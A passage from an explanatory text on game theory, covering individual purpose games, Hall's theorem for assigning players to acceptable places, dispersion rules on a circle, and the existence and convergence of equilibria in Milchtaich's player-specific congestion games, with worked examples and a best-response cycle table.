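An individual purpose game needs as many goals as players, so a survey with four goals could at most show that groups of four fit the model. Each player must also be willing to achieve their own goal alone. Suppose each person would put in twice the effort that one goal needs and divide it among the goals as in the survey, with every division equally likely. A person would then achieve a goal alone only if it got more than half of their effort, which happens for half of all people. The chance that four people would each achieve a different goal alone is 0.6%. The chance that a group has at least one such person for every goal is 25% with ten people and 74% with 20, compared with 78% and 99% for the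 chance that every goal is someone's favourite.

Even this is generous, since people who would give most of a public budget to health may be unwilling to give up much of their own time for it. Although the survey is good evidence that people's priorities vary, it does little to show that groups meet the premises of Bindewald's theorem.

Bindewald also discusses two strategies for achieving several goals, "majority" and "heroic effort". In his earlier model, a heroic effort is the largest contribution a member can make to a goal, like that of the volunteer who gives a whole day to the roof. The heroic effort strategy suits goals with a few devoted supporters, and large groups are more likely to include such people. The majority strategy suits goals that many people put first, but those people still have to agree on how to share the work.

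### Acceptable places

Players who accept several places don't all need to get their favourites. By Hall's theorem, each player can have a different acceptable place exactly when, for every *k*, any *k* players accept at least *k* places between them. If Ana and Ben both accept only the airport, this condition fails however many other places there are.

A little more flexibility makes it much more likely that everyone can have a different place they accept. If three friends each accept just one of three places, chosen at random, this is possible 22% of the time. If each accepts two, it is possible 89% of the time, because it fails only when all three reject the same place. For four friends and four places, accepting two places instead of one raises the figure from 9% to 74%.

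Flexible players still have to find the assignment. In the circle that Alpern and Reyniers describe, player 1 can use locations 1 and 2, player 2 can use locations 2 and 3, and so on. Players see how many people are at each of their two locations, but not who those people are.

With three players, a simple rule separates everyone within one period. A player moves if they share a location and their other location is empty, and otherwise stays. With four players, the same rule works from 10 of the 16 possible starting positions and never works from the other six.

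In four of those six, two players block each other without sharing a location. For example, players 1 and 4 might share location 1, while player 2 is alone at location 2 and player 3 is alone at location 4. Location 3 is empty, and only players 2 and 3 can use it. The group can separate only if player 2 or player 3 moves, so a rule that keeps lone players in place can't always succeed.

In the other two positions, the players are in two pairs, and each player's other location is empty. Everybody sees the same thing, so under any deterministic rule they all move or all stay, and end up in two pairs again. The players therefore need to randomise in these positions, even though their different options distinguish them to an outside observer.

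### Tastes and the search for an equilibrium

The potential argument doesn't cover congestion games in which players have different tastes. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) proves by a different method that these games still have a pure equilibrium if each player chooses one action and their payoff from it never rises as more people choose it.

His proof adds the players one at a time. Suppose the players so far are in equilibrium and a new one joins the action they like best. Someone already there may now prefer to leave, which may lead someone at the next action to leave, and so on. At each step, only one action has an extra player compared with the old equilibrium. A player who moves prefers their new action even when it has the extra player and the others don't, so they never have a reason to move again. Each player moves at most once, so the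 chain ends in an equilibrium.

Players who simply move whenever they can gain may not find it, even if everyone has a different favourite. In one of Milchtaich's examples, with his payoffs multiplied by three, each player gets 2 for being alone at their favourite and 1 for being alone at their second choice. Sharing the second choice costs 1/2, and sharing the favourite costs 1. Each player has a third option that is so bad that they never use it. Suppose Ana's favourite is the terminal and her second choice the airport. Ben's are the station and the terminal, and Clara's are the airport and the station. They can then go round in a circle:

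| Ana | Ben | Clara | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| airport | station | station | Ana to the terminal |
| terminal | station | station | Ben to the terminal |
| terminal | terminal | station | Clara to the airport |
| terminal | terminal | airport | Ana to the airport |
| airport | terminal | airport | Ben to the station |
| airport | station | airport | Clara to the station |

After the last move, everyone is back where they started, but this happens only with exactly this order of moves. At every step, a second player also wants to move, and if that player goes first, all three end up in different places. If chance decides who moves, they settle after two moves on average. But if they each start at one of their two usable places at random, they end up at their second choices half the time.

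Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, study larger circles with the same kind of preferences, in which sharing the favourite is worse than sharing the second choice. Suppose one unbroken stretch of the circle is on its favourites and the rest are on their second choices. If the next mover is picked at random, each move is equally likely to raise or lower the number of players on their favourites by one, until everyone is on a favourite or nobody is. With 100 players, half of them on their favourites, this takes 2,500 moves on average, and half the time it ends with nobody on a favourite. On a circle, players can cycle only with this kind of preference. Ackermann and Röglin conjecture that settling can take far longer when players have more than two options, but they support this with simulations rather than a proof.

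Milchtaich's result that a pure equilibrium exists requires each player to add the same amount to crowding. He mentions an experiment in which six sticklebacks, fed from two ends of a tank, split up roughly in proportion to the food at each end. An equilibrium would also exist if the fish had different tastes in food. But if some fish eat faster than others and there are more than two feeding places, there may be no pure equilibrium. In his example, three players with weights of 1, 2 and 3 are arranged in a ring. Each has two usable options and wants only to do the opposite of the player before them. In any such ring with an odd number of players, at least one player always wants to switch.
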